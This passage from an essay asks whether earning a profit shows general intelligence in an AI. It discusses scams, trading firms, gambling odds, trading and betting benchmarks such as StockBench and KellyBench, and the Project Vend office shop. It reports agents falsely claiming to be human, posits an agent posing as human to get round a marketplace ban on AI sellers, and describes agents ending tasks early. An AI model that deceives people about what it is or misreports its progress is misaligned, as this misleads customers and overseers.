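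Scams that need a conversation have different economics, because somebody has to deal with the people who reply. In 2012 the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used this cost to explain why so many emails about stolen African riches openly mention Nigeria, even though the Nigerian scam is well known. According to StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argues that the scammer's largest cost is the time spent on people who answer the first email but later realize it is a scam and never pay, and that an absurd story puts those people off at the start.

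Suppose each reply costs a scammer $20 in time and each victim loses $1,000. A believable email draws 1,000 replies and 15 victims, so the scammer takes $15,000, spends $20,000 and loses $5,000. An absurd email draws only 100 replies but 10 victims, so he takes $10,000, spends $2,000 and makes $8,000. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley) argues that an attacker has to separate the people worth pursuing from the rest. The absurd email does this without any skill on the scammer's part, because recipients sort themselves by choosing whether to reply.

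Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Beginners may send most of the Nigerian emails because the format is cheap and familiar, and most of them may earn nothing. Herley's argument shows that an absurd message can be the profitable choice, but it is unclear whether it usually is.

The same arithmetic suggests that if a language model handled each reply for 10 cents, the believable email would make $14,900 and the absurd one $9,990, so a scammer would do better with the believable one. Cheaper replies would raise his profit from $8,000 to $14,900. Any system that wrote passable replies at that price would earn him the same, even if it could do nothing else.

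### Where the money comes from

All these businesses repeat one action many times, and a single formula covers them:

$$\text{profit} = N \times (p \times v - c) - F$$

N is the number of attempts, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, v is the revenue from a success, c is the cost of an attempt, and F is the fixed costs, such as writing the software. For Storm's pharmacy campaign, p was about 0.00000008 and v was about $49 after the pharmacy's share, so the campaign could make money only if a message cost less than about four millionths of a dollar. For a market maker, p is close to one half, v is a fraction of a cent per share, and N is in the millions each day.

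Greater ability at the task mostly raises p, but the other quantities can change with no change in ability. A faster connection to the exchange raises N, as it did for the Swedish firms, and using someone else's infected computer pushes c towards zero. Size can also lower costs. The brokerage Themis Trading quoted Virtu's statement that its large volume generally placed it in the best tiers for brokerage, clearing and exchange fees. A newcomer with identical software would pay more for each trade and might lose money.

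So a narrow system can be profitable if someone finds one action for which p times v exceeds c and sets the system to repeat it. The formula doesn't require the system to find that action itself, or to find another when the first stops being profitable.

How strongly a profit suggests general intelligence depends on how often narrow systems make money. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, the result changed greatly depending on whether 1% or 10% of the narrow ones did. Among the 16 high-frequency firms in the Swedish study, the median firm made 6,990 kronor a day on trading before costs, so most of them were profitable by that measure. These were professional firms already active enough to study, and the rate among all narrow systems must be far lower. But a system that someone shows off for its profit has also been selected for success, so the rate among professional firms may be more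 relevant.

### Does the intelligence belong to the designers?

A defender of the profit test could reply that these profits all depend on people's general intelligence. People chose the parking meter's street and set its price, and they repair it when it breaks. Engineers wrote the trading programs, and managers decided which markets to enter and whether to pay for a faster connection. On this view, profit is a reliable sign of general intelligence, and the only mistake is to attribute that intelligence to the machine.

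The facts behind this reply are well supported. Kanich and colleagues credit Storm's creators with cunningly exploiting people's social expectations, citing a campaign released around 1 April and disguised as an April Fool's joke. The software that sent the messages didn't understand the joke. At Virtu, according to the filing that Themis Trading quoted, the risk system locks down any strategy whose revenue goes outside preset limits and alerts management. It does this even when a strategy suddenly earns far too much, because the strategy has run into something its designers didn't expect.

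But this reply defeats the purpose of the test, which is to learn about the AI from its profit. If a profit may reflect either the system's ability or its staff's, someone who knows only the profit can't tell which. She has to find out who did what, which requires a different kind of evidence.

The reply also applies too widely. A generally intelligent AI would have human designers too, and we wouldn't want to credit them with everything it did. Chollet's approach offers a reasonable way to divide the credit, by asking who coped with situations that nobody had prepared for. In Sweden, the fastest reaction time fell from about 62 to about 10 microseconds in five years, and by 2014 the rest of the top five had caught up with the leader. A program that was fastest in 2010 and was then left unchanged would have been about six times slower than its main rivals by the end. Staff kept the firms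 competitive, so the staff deserve the credit for adapting.

This suggests leaving a system alone and seeing how long its profit lasts. Something has to change during the test that the designers did not foresee, such as a supplier going bankrupt or customers losing interest in the product. Otherwise, a parking meter on a busy street could pass by staying profitable for years.

Gode and Sunder's random traders pose another problem for the defender, because hardly any human ability went into them. Anyone could write one in a few minutes, and their gains came from the rules of the auction and the values that the experimenters assigned. Crediting the intelligence of the double auction's inventors doesn't solve the problem, because by that standard every profit has a clever person somewhere behind it, and profit no longer distinguishes one system from another.

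Current AI agents make it even harder to tell how much of a profit is due to the system, because the system may be able to do many kinds of tasks while its owner may still do much of the thinking. Suppose an owner gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to sell phone cases, but chooses the supplier and steps in whenever an order goes wrong. The shop makes $3,000. If the owner could have made $2,800 with ordinary shop software and the same effort, the agent has added $200.

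## How much of a profit can be luck?

The $200 that the agent added might also be luck. A celebrity may have carried the same phone case that month, and the next month the agent might do worse than the ordinary shop software. Luck in selling phone cases is hard to measure, but in gambling we know the odds exactly, so we can calculate how often someone with no skill would pass a given profit test.

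### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

Suleyman wanted an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million by selling a product, but someone who sees only the final balance cannot tell how the AI got there. Suppose it goes to a casino that offers even odds on the toss of a fair coin, and plays until it has either $1 million or nothing. A fair bet leaves its average fortune unchanged, so however large its bets, its average final fortune is still $100,000. If P is the chance of ending with $1 million, then

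$$P \times 1{,}000{,}000 + (1-P) \times 0 = 100{,}000$$

and P is 1/10. No plan can do better. If the AI sometimes stopped with, say, $300,000, that money would count towards the same average and leave less room for the million. Siegrist, in *How to Gamble If You Must*, an article based on the classic book by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage, shows that in a fair game the chance is the stake divided by the target, whether the gambler bets a dollar at a time or everything at once.

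Bets in real casinos favor the house. An American roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins with probability p = 18/38, or 47.4%, and loses with probability q = 52.6%. Dubins and Savage proved that when the odds are against the gambler, the best strategy is "bold play", which means always betting everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less (Schweinsberg, 2018, *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*).

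With $100,000, bold play means doubling to $200,000, $400,000 and $800,000, which takes three wins in a row and has a chance of p³, or 10.6%. The AI now needs only $200,000 more, so it bets $200,000. If it loses, it has $600,000 and bets $400,000. If it loses again, it is back to $200,000, and two wins would return it to $800,000. Let y be the chance of reaching $1 million from $800,000. Then

$$y = p + qp + q^2p^2y, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = \frac{p + pq}{1 - p^2q^2} \approx 0.771$$

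Multiplying 0.106 by 0.771 gives 0.082, so an AI that can only bet on red has about an 8.2% chance of passing if the casino sets no limit on bets.

Small bets make a lucky profit at roulette much less likely, because the casino's advantage applies to every bet. By Siegrist's formula for constant bets, an AI that started with $100,000 and bet $10,000 on red each time would reach $1 million about once in 20,000 attempts. An AI that could win 55% of its even-odds bets would reach the same target 87% of the time by betting $10,000 at a time, but only 14% of the time with bold play, which means always betting as much as it can without overshooting the target. In a single attempt at a high target, a skilled AI that takes large risks can therefore fail, while an unskilled one that takes the same risks can succeed.

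In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, profit became weak evidence of general intelligence once 10% of the 90 narrow systems made money. Narrow systems could reach that rate on this test just by gambling at fair odds.

### Many entrants, one winner

Suppose 20 AIs with no skill each take $100,000 to the fair casino and gamble independently. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9^20, or 12%, so the chance that at least one turns its stake into $1 million is 88%. At the roulette table it would still be 82%. At fair odds, two of the 20 succeed on average, and their combined $2 million equals what the group started with, so the group as a whole makes no profit. News coverage would probably focus on the two winners.

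This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by only the members that remain visible. A single company can produce it by running 20 copies of its agent and publicizing the best one. The copies would have to make different bets, because if they all made the same bets on the same spins, they would win or lose together and the chance of at least one winner would fall back to 10%.

### How long skill takes to show

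Most investors want steady returns, so they often summarize a trader's record by its Sharpe ratio. This is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns, which measures how widely they vary. A fund that beats safe bonds by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

Even a skilled fund like this one has a 31% chance of falling behind the bonds in any single year, if returns follow a bell curve. Over several years the good and bad luck partly cancels. After T years the fund is ahead by 5T points on average, while chance typically moves the total by 10√T points. Dividing the first by the second gives the t-statistic, which tells us how large the gain is compared with what chance would typically produce:

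$$t \approx \text{Sharpe ratio} \times \sqrt{T}$$

Researchers commonly look for a t-statistic of about 2, which a fund with no skill would reach about once in 44 attempts. A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs √T to be 4, which takes about 16 years. A fund with a ratio of 1 needs four years, and one with a ratio of 2 needs one year. The market-making program in the earlier example made a daily profit about 14 times the typical swing, so a single day would be enough.

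The rule assumes that luck is independent from year to year and that the trader's skill stays the same. It can mislead badly when large losses are rare. Someone who sells earthquake insurance may look highly skilled for 15 years and then lose everything in the sixteenth.

A t-statistic of 2 also means much less when it comes from the best of many attempts. If someone tries 20 worthless strategies for a year each, the best of them will have a t-statistic of about 1.9 on average. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) points out that statisticians had worked out how searching inflates results before language-model agents arrived, but work on such agents has largely ignored their findings. The paper proposes a system that records every strategy it tries and adjusts the best result downward accordingly.

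### StockBench

In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) gave language models $100,000 each in simulated money to trade the shares of 20 large American companies over 82 trading days, from 3 March to 30 June 2025. Every morning, each model received share prices, recent news and company figures and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs of each model and compared the results with buying equal amounts of all 20 shares on the first day and keeping them.

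That passive investor gained 0.4%. Eight of the 13 ranked models gained more. Qwen3-235B-Think had the highest return, 2.5%, and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest, a loss of 2.8%. Chen and colleagues note that most models beat the passive investor, yet they conclude that current agents "rarely outperform simple baselines". Their conclusion is probably the better guide, because the simulation did not include trading costs.

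The differences between models were also small compared with the noise. Kimi-K2 came first on a combined score for return and risk, and its return was 1.5 points better than the passive investor's. But its returns over three runs on the same data had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, and GPT-OSS-120B's had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The test lasted only 82 trading days, about a third of a year, so an agent would need a Sharpe ratio of about 3.5 to reach a t-statistic of 2.

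Small changes to the test changed the results. Kimi-K2 lost 4.6% when it could trade only five companies' shares, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with 30. Chen and colleagues also compared a falling market (January to April 2025) with a rising one (May to August). GPT-OSS-120B ranked last in the falling market and first in the rising one. Every model did worse than the passive investor while prices fell and better while they rose.

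Someone who simply held riskier shares would show the same pattern. Investors distinguish beta, the part of a return that comes from moving with the market, from alpha, the remainder, which might reflect skill. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title and cites a similar result from *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), which tested agents on Chinese shares. Most of those agents' earnings came from moving with the market or from favouring a particular type of share, such as small-company shares.

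### Alpha Arena

The American start-up Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which AI models traded with real money. In the first season, six models each received $10,000 to trade contracts on cryptocurrency prices. They could take positions worth up to 20 times their own money, and they saw market data but no news. In the second, called Season 1.5, eight models traded tokens that tracked the prices of American technology shares. They entered four contests, with $10,000 in each. One had no special rules, one forced the models to limit their losses, one let them see how their rivals were doing, and one allowed more borrowing.

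| | Season 1 | Season 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2025) | 18 October to early November | 20 November to early December |
| Models | 6 | 8 |
| Total stake | $60,000 | $320,000 |
| Results in profit | 2 of 6 | 6 of 32 |
| Leaders | Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek v3.1 | Grok 4.20, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 |

The dates and rules come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). It reports that Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek gained 4.9% in the first season, which matches the balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. The two articles differ on how much the other four models lost, but both put GPT-5 last, with a loss of around 60%. By either set of figures, the six models together lost nearly 30% of their money.

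Ross (2025) reports in *Zero alpha*, a post on his personal blog, that partway through the contest, around 27 October, both Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. Both would have passed a test of doubling the stake that day, but neither would have passed a week or so later. Ross wrote a program that traded the same cryptocurrencies at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. It did as well as the best model's mid-contest result about 10% of the time. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do so is 47%. The real contestants all traded the same few coins, so they were not independent, but doubling the stake was clearly not proof of skill.

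In Season 1.5 the models as a group lost about a third of their money. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* (2025) quotes a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, announcing that Grok 4.20 gained 12% on average and made a profit in all four contests. Those were four of the six profitable results. If the six had been spread at random among the 32 results, the chance that some model would have profited in all four contests would be about 1 in 300.

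That is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because the four contests covered the same shares in the same two weeks. A model that happened to be right about the direction of Nvidia's share price could profit in all of them. Four contests in four different months would have been far better evidence.

The models' ranking also changed between seasons. GPT-5 came last in the first season, and its successor, GPT-5.1, came second in the next. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than half its money in the first season, and Gemini 3 finished third in the next. The newer versions may have been better traders, but the market and the rules had also changed, so luck could explain the new ranking equally well. Qwen made only 43 trades in the first season but 1,418 in the Season 1.5 contest that showed the models their rivals' results, where Grok made 158.

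Other contests look similar. According to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, the blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two. Someone reporting only the winners could have shown 11 successes out of 11. Secrecy may also hide some successes. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says that no AI trading bot he follows has shown a lasting edge, but he expects people whose bots start working to keep quiet about it.

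### Testing on the past

Testing an AI on old prices, which traders call a back-test, is faster than waiting years for skill to show. A program can work through 16 years of prices in an afternoon, and *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* describes FinSABER, a set of back-tests that covers two decades and more than 100 traded assets. But a language model has been trained on text about those years. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 could correctly describe how Apple's share price had moved in 2021 without looking anything up. A model that "trades" Apple shares in a simulated 2021 may be recalling how the price moved, which researchers call information leakage.

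*Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares in the middle of 2021, which the training data could have covered, and again in the second half of 2024, which it could not. Market conditions were comparable, but all five agents did much worse in the later period. The Sharpe ratio of TradingAgents, in which several copies of a model work together, fell by 56%, even though *Profit Mirage* describes that system's design as a partial defence against leakage.

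Hiding later documents from the model does not solve the problem. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's news search or memory may let in information from after the simulated date, and that even if they don't, the model may already know what happened next. A timing error of a few minutes can also distort a back-test. If a company reports good results five minutes after the market closes, nobody can trade on them until the next morning, but a simulation that records only the date of the news may let the agent buy at that day's price.

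*From Knowing to Doing* tries to prevent the model from recognizing what it is trading. It hides the company names, the dates, both or neither in the Chinese share data it gives agents, then tests whether ten "attackers" can work out what was hidden. Hiding this information changed both how the agents traded and how much they made. Earlier research cited in the paper found that telling a model not to use its memory does not work.

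The effect of leakage may vary. *TradingMoE* (2026) tested its trading method on cryptocurrency prices from 2025, using a model released in September 2024, before those prices existed. A model released in March 2026 got only modestly different results on the same prices, so leakage seems to have added little. But both models were small and may remember less about old prices than GPT-4o does.

The surest way to prevent a model from profiting by remembering market history is to test it only on data from after its training ended. A new model may have only a few months of such data, but a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs about 16 years of results to show that its profits are unlikely to be luck. The model's developers would replace it many times over in that period, and its record would be weak evidence of how well the replacements trade.

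### What repetition removes

Repeated trials remove luck only if the luck differs between them. StockBench ran each model three times, which helps average out the model's own randomness, but all three runs covered the same 82 days. If those days happened to suit a model that tended to buy technology shares, all three runs benefited. Averaging over different months and markets would reduce that kind of luck too.

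A few independent trials make it much harder to succeed by luck. If each of the 20 unskilled gamblers has to turn $100,000 into $1 million three times, starting afresh each time, one gambler's chance at fair odds falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000. The chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds falls from 88% to 2%. The AI that wins 55% of its bets and stakes $10,000 at a time still has a 65% chance of passing all three trials.

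However, that AI need not be generally intelligent. It might know only that one bookmaker sets poor odds on drawn football matches, and it could keep winning until the bookmaker noticed. More trials would make us surer that its advantage was real, but they would all test the same bet. Virtu's program made money almost every day for five years, but that record gave no reason to think it could do unrelated work, such as selling phone cases.

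## Can a broadly capable agent fail to make money because of its circumstances?

An AI that wins 55% of its bets earns nothing if no bookmaker will open an account for it. Its ability hasn't changed, so the profit test gives a false negative. In the earlier example of 100 AI systems, five of the ten general ones made money, and so did one of the 90 narrow ones. That leaves 94 unprofitable systems, five of them general, so learning that a system makes no money lowers its chance of being general from 10% to about 5%. If circumstances stopped nine of the ten general systems from earning, the chance would be 9 in 98, or about 9%, and we would learn almost nothing from the failure.

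### Law and access

A business has to sign contracts, hold money and use other companies' services. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a paper on whether AI agents could pay for their own operation, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note that legal systems do not recognize AI software as an independent legal actor and usually hold its developers or operators liable for what it does. An agent also has no personal identity, which makes it hard to get a bank account. Online platforms can suspend its accounts or change their rules, as has happened to agents in real-money trials.

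Similar obstacles have kept capable people from making money. Until 1870, a married woman's earnings in England belonged by law to her husband. Nearly every wife in the country would have failed a test of ability based on personal profit, however capable she was.

An AI's owner can remove much of this obstacle by opening the accounts and signing the contracts herself, but her help makes the profit weaker evidence of what the agent can do.

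### Capital

An agent that earns 5% a year on its capital makes $5,000 from $100,000 but only $5 from $100. If its computing costs $200 a year, it is profitable in the first case and loses $195 in the second, although its skill is the same.

Economists have studied whether lack of money keeps capable people from starting businesses. David Evans and Boyan Jovanovic (1989), in *An Estimated Model of Entrepreneurial Choice under Liquidity Constraints*, followed American men in the late 1970s and found that wealthier men were more likely to leave a job and start a business. They estimated that a founder could invest at most about one and a half times his own wealth in the business. By that estimate, someone with $20,000 who needed $50,000 of equipment could have invested only about $30,000.

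Wealthier men may also have been better at business. *Sticking It Out* (Holtz-Eakin, Joulfaian and Rosen, 1994) therefore looked at inheritances, which depend much less on the heir's own skill. It used heirs' tax returns to compare 1981 with 1985. Among people already running a business on their own, a $150,000 inheritance raised the chance of still running it in 1985 by 1.3 percentage points. If the business survived, its receipts grew by almost 20%. Capital therefore affected how much these businesses sold more than whether they survived.

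Erik Hurst and Annamaria Lusardi (2004) challenged this research in *Liquidity Constraints, Household Wealth, and Entrepreneurship*. They found that the chance of starting a business hardly rose with wealth except among the richest 5% or so of households, and that people who would inherit money in the future were more likely to start a business now. A future inheritance can't fund a business today unless somebody lends against it, so inheritances probably also reflect other advantages of coming from a wealthy family. Lack of capital may therefore stop fewer capable people than the earlier studies suggested. An AI with $10,000 can usually find some business to start, but that amount will limit what it can earn.

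### Why competition removes profit

Suppose an agent sells 100 phone cases a day at $20 each, and each costs it $12 including shipping and computing. It makes a profit of $800 a day. A second, equally capable agent offers the same case at $19 and takes most of the customers. The two agents keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $12 and neither can gain by cutting it again. At $12.10, with 50 sales each, both make $5 a day. They are running their shops as well as before, but nearly all of the $800 now goes to customers through lower prices.

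Competition leaves the surviving shops with some accounting profit. An owner who could earn 4% a year in bonds will close a shop that earns her less, so the shops that remain must return about that much. Economists call this a normal return, and earning it takes no unusual ability.

Businesses can keep larger profits if they have something rivals cannot copy, such as a patent or the fastest connection to a stock exchange. An AI's ability is unusually easy to copy. If a developer sells the same agent to 1,000 shopkeepers, each gains an advantage over shopkeepers without it, but none over the other 999. Qu and colleagues similarly expect agents to push down pay for online tasks that are easy to standardize, because agents can run continuously and copy themselves cheaply. If a person charges $100 for a translation that an agent can produce for 50 cents of computing, competing agents may end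 up selling it for little more than 50 cents.

Betting markets allow an exact version of this argument. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, describe a test of AI agents that bet on football, named after the mathematician John Kelly, who in 1956 worked out how much a gambler with better information should stake. Suppose a bettor thinks outcome x has probability p(x), while the odds imply q(x). Fair odds pay 1/q(x) for every pound staked on x. If the bettor divides all its money among the possible outcomes in proportion to its own beliefs, then whenever x happens its money is multiplied by p(x)/q(x). The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of that number, weighted by the true probabilities p*(x):

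$$g = \sum_{x} p^*(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The growth rate is positive only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, by the formula's measure. Suppose the home team in each of 100 matches has a 60% chance of winning, and the odds imply 50%. A bettor who knows the true chance has a growth rate of 0.020 per match, which typically multiplies its money by about 7.5 over the 100 matches. If the odds imply 55%, the growth rate falls to 0.005 and its money typically grows by only about 66%.

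If many agents know that the true chance is 60%, their bets push the odds until those imply 60% too. Then p equals q, so every ratio in the formula is 1, its logarithm is 0, and nobody's money grows. An agent with perfect knowledge earns nothing in a market full of agents with the same knowledge. In practice, some profit probably has to remain, because nobody would pay to gather information that earned nothing.

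Overconfidence can turn an advantage into a loss. If the odds imply that the home team has a 50% chance of winning, and a bettor believes the chance is 70% when it is really 60%, each bet still has a positive average return. But the bettor stakes too much and typically loses about a fifth of its money over 100 matches.

A bookmaker also keeps a margin, which was 5.3% in KellyBench. At that margin, a bet on a team with a 60% chance of winning makes money on average only if the bookmaker estimates the chance at below about 57%.

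### How many human businesses survive?

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 79.6% of private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013 survived for one year, 50.6% for five years and 34.7% for ten. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics found that 38.4% of businesses born in 2019 survived for five years. ABC Money's *UK business births rise to 326,000 as deaths fall to 271,000* (2026) reports that the five-year survival rate for businesses born in 2020 ranged from 34.6% in the West Midlands to 43.8% in Northern Ireland. Almost everyone who starts a business is generally intelligent by any standard that ordinary adults can meet. Yet if the test of general intelligence were keeping a new business open for five years, about half of the American attempts and three fifths of the British ones would fail.

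Business survival figures do not directly measure profit. The British figures count a business as surviving if it had any turnover or employees during the year, even if it lost money. A healthy firm counts as a death if its owner closes it to retire. The American figures cover establishments, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2010) defines as economic units, usually at a single location, so a branch closed by a profitable chain also counts as a closure. The West Midlands figure is low partly because many businesses there registered at the same address and later disappeared.

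The differences between industries are better evidence that circumstances matter. Over ten years, 50.5% of American establishments in farming, forestry and fishing survived, compared with 24.5% in mining, quarrying, and oil and gas extraction. In the second group, the survival rate fell by 15.3 percentage points between March 2015 and March 2016, after oil prices had collapsed. That was twice the fall for all industries together. The people running these businesses are very unlikely to have suddenly become less able.

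### KellyBench: weak agents or an efficient market?

KellyBench simulates the 120 matchdays of the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. On each matchday, the agent sees the fixtures and the bookmakers' final odds, and can write programs to forecast the results. It then bets on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match will have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It has match results since 1993 and detailed player statistics since 2008, but no internet access. It must bet at least a penny on every matchday.

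Grady and colleagues at the company General Reasoning ran each of five models through the season five times and scaled the results to a starting balance of £100,000. They also asked experts from betting funds to help write a 52-point rubric for judging each agent's strategy. Its criteria include whether the agent adjusts its stakes by a version of Kelly's rule and whether it treats newly promoted teams differently.

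| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 12.7% |

Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything.

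Many of the losses came from mistakes that had little to do with the market. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for setting its stakes, never used it, and then accidentally bet about £114,000, or 98% of its remaining money, on a single match. In eight runs the agent declared the season over before it ended.

The agents were also poor at dealing with change. Luton Town had just been promoted and had not played in the top division since 1992, so the data contained none of its Premier League matches. In one run GLM-5 noticed this and stopped betting on Luton, but it kept betting freely on Burnley and Sheffield United, the other two promoted teams. Runs in which the agent kept adapting its approach lost 11.1% on average, and those in which it never did lost 70.0%. A statistical method that Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles published in 1997 lost 15.4%, less than three of the five models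 lost on average. (The paper's discussion claims that it beat all five, which its own results contradict.)

But the market was also very hard to beat. Grady and colleagues acknowledge that Premier League betting is widely considered one of the most efficient prediction markets in the world. The final odds could reflect late injury news that the agents did not receive. All five models made worse forecasts than the bookmakers on the bets the models placed.

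The human results support the same conclusion. Grady and colleagues gave two people a week each to build a forecasting model. One had five years' experience in deep learning but none in betting, and lost 4.3%. The other had spent two years building football models, scored 73.1% on the strategy rubric and gained 5.1%. That gain came from only 39 bets, and by the bettor's own probabilities the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money. When Grady and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 the rubric in advance, its strategy score rose to 55.0% and its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7%.

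An agent could have finished the season with almost exactly its starting balance by betting a penny on each matchday, which would have beaten the average result of every model in the table. The large losses are therefore evidence that the agents were weak, since any agent could have avoided them. The lack of profit is much weaker evidence because there was so little profit to be made. In one run, GPT-5.4 worked out that its forecasts were slightly worse than the bookmakers' and bet pennies on 60% of the matchdays. That run would fail a profit test, though the agent showed better judgement than most of the others.

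Grady and colleagues argue that the benchmark is useful even if the market is efficient, because the low strategy scores show that the models did not use information that was available to them. This defence is fair, but it relies on expert judgement of how the agents worked rather than on what they earned.

The results are also limited because all 25 runs covered the same season, which had ended before the models' training did. In one run GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, though it followed its statistical model instead. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) avoided this problem in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* by having newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, forecast all 104 matches of a tournament played after the models were trained.

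KellyBench also does not deduct computing costs from the agents' returns. A run with a model like GPT-5.4 costs about $2,000. The balance before scaling was £220, so even the best run, which gained 34.1%, won only about £75. With £100,000 in real money, and odds that did not move in response to its bets, the same percentage gain would have covered the computing cost many times over.

### Capability and deployment

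Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI in *Position*. One of their six principles for defining AGI is to focus on potential rather than deployment. If a system can demonstrably perform the required tasks at the required level, they would call it an AGI even if nobody uses it. They object to definitions that require AI to have replaced a certain share of workers, because those make AGI depend on legal, social and ethical hurdles as well as on the technology. A definition that asks whether AI could replace those workers avoids this problem.

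They apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. A system may be able to do such work without producing that value, for instance because the law forbids its use or firms are slow to adopt it. They also don't require physical ability, so an agent that could run a plumbing firm's office but couldn't fit a pipe might still qualify.

Under the principle, a system still has to demonstrate that it can do the work; its developer's assertion is not enough. Morris and colleagues criticize Suleyman's $100,000 test for being narrower than OpenAI's definition and for targeting only financial profit, which might encourage harmful behaviour. But they don't reject business tasks, and they praise the test for using a complex task that people value.

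Legal obstacles are the easiest circumstances to separate from ability, because a tester can give the agent a simulated bank account and see how it manages the money. Competition is harder to remove because pricing well partly means predicting what rivals will do. A simulated shop without rivals would leave out some of the skill the test is supposed to measure.

### Is coping with obstacles part of general ability?

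A defender of the profit test can reply that generally intelligent people find ways around obstacles. Someone without capital can borrow, find a partner or start a business that needs no stock. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's definition of AGI, which Morris and colleagues discuss, requires "resourcefulness and reliability" comparable to or beyond human intelligence. Morris and colleagues also say that a general system must be able to learn new tasks and know when to ask for help. In Legg and Hutter's formula, obstacles are part of the environment, and a system that copes with them collects more reward. On this view, an agent that gives up because one website has closed its account has a real weakness.

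This reply is good when a capable agent could be expected to find a way around the obstacle. An agent with $10,000 can't open a car factory, but it can sell phone cases. An agent without a bank account may be able to use a cryptocurrency wallet, which belongs to whoever holds its secret key, and Qu and colleagues point to computing services that accept cryptocurrency.

A broadly capable agent can fail to make money when the only way around an obstacle is to break the rules. If a marketplace bans AI sellers, an agent that obeys the ban earns nothing there, while one that pretends to be human may make a profit. Both could be equally good at running a shop, but the profit test would rank the dishonest one higher.

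Resourcefulness doesn't help an agent much against equally resourceful rivals. If 1,000 copies of an agent all stop selling phone cases to look for a less crowded market, many will probably choose the same one.

The reply also makes it possible to deny that the test ever gives a false negative, because one can blame almost any failure on a lack of resourcefulness, including that of the deep-learning researcher who lost 4.3%. It is fairer to compare an agent with capable people who have the same money and follow the same rules. In KellyBench, one of the two people made a small profit and the other a small loss, so an agent's failure to make money there is little evidence about its general ability. But neither person lost more than 5%, while three of the five models lost more than half their money on average, and the efficiency of the market does not excuse losses that large.

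## What happened when AI agents were told to earn real money?

KellyBench's agents bet only simulated money. Since 2025, some companies have let AI agents run businesses with real money and customers. Nearly every agent lost money in the well-documented trials, most of which come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how AI agents behave on their own, and Bottleneck Labs, a research group.

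The do-nothing baseline is the result of an agent that never acts and so ends with the money it started with. Most of the agents in these trials lost money and finished below this baseline.

### A shop in an office fridge

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model's instructions gave it an opening balance, told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock and set the prices, and it could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff refilled the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the wholesaler without telling Claudius, whose emails never went to anyone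 outside the experiment.

Claudius did some of the job well. It quickly found two suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that an employee wanted, and it refused orders for dangerous items. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others ordered metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, and its net worth fell most sharply when it bought a large batch and sold it for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also claimed to be a person and promised to make deliveries in a blue blazer.

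Employees talked Claudius into many discounts. A 25% discount on an item bought for $2 and priced at $2.50 would lower the price to $1.88, a loss of 12 cents. One employee questioned the point of a 25% discount for Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again.

The shop lost money, so Claudius did worse than an agent that did nothing. Its circumstances don't excuse much of the loss, because it had a working shop, no rent to pay and customers eager to buy. It also turned down an easy profit of about $85 on the soft drink. The loss is good evidence of poor judgement, although few shopkeepers face so many customers trying to trick them.

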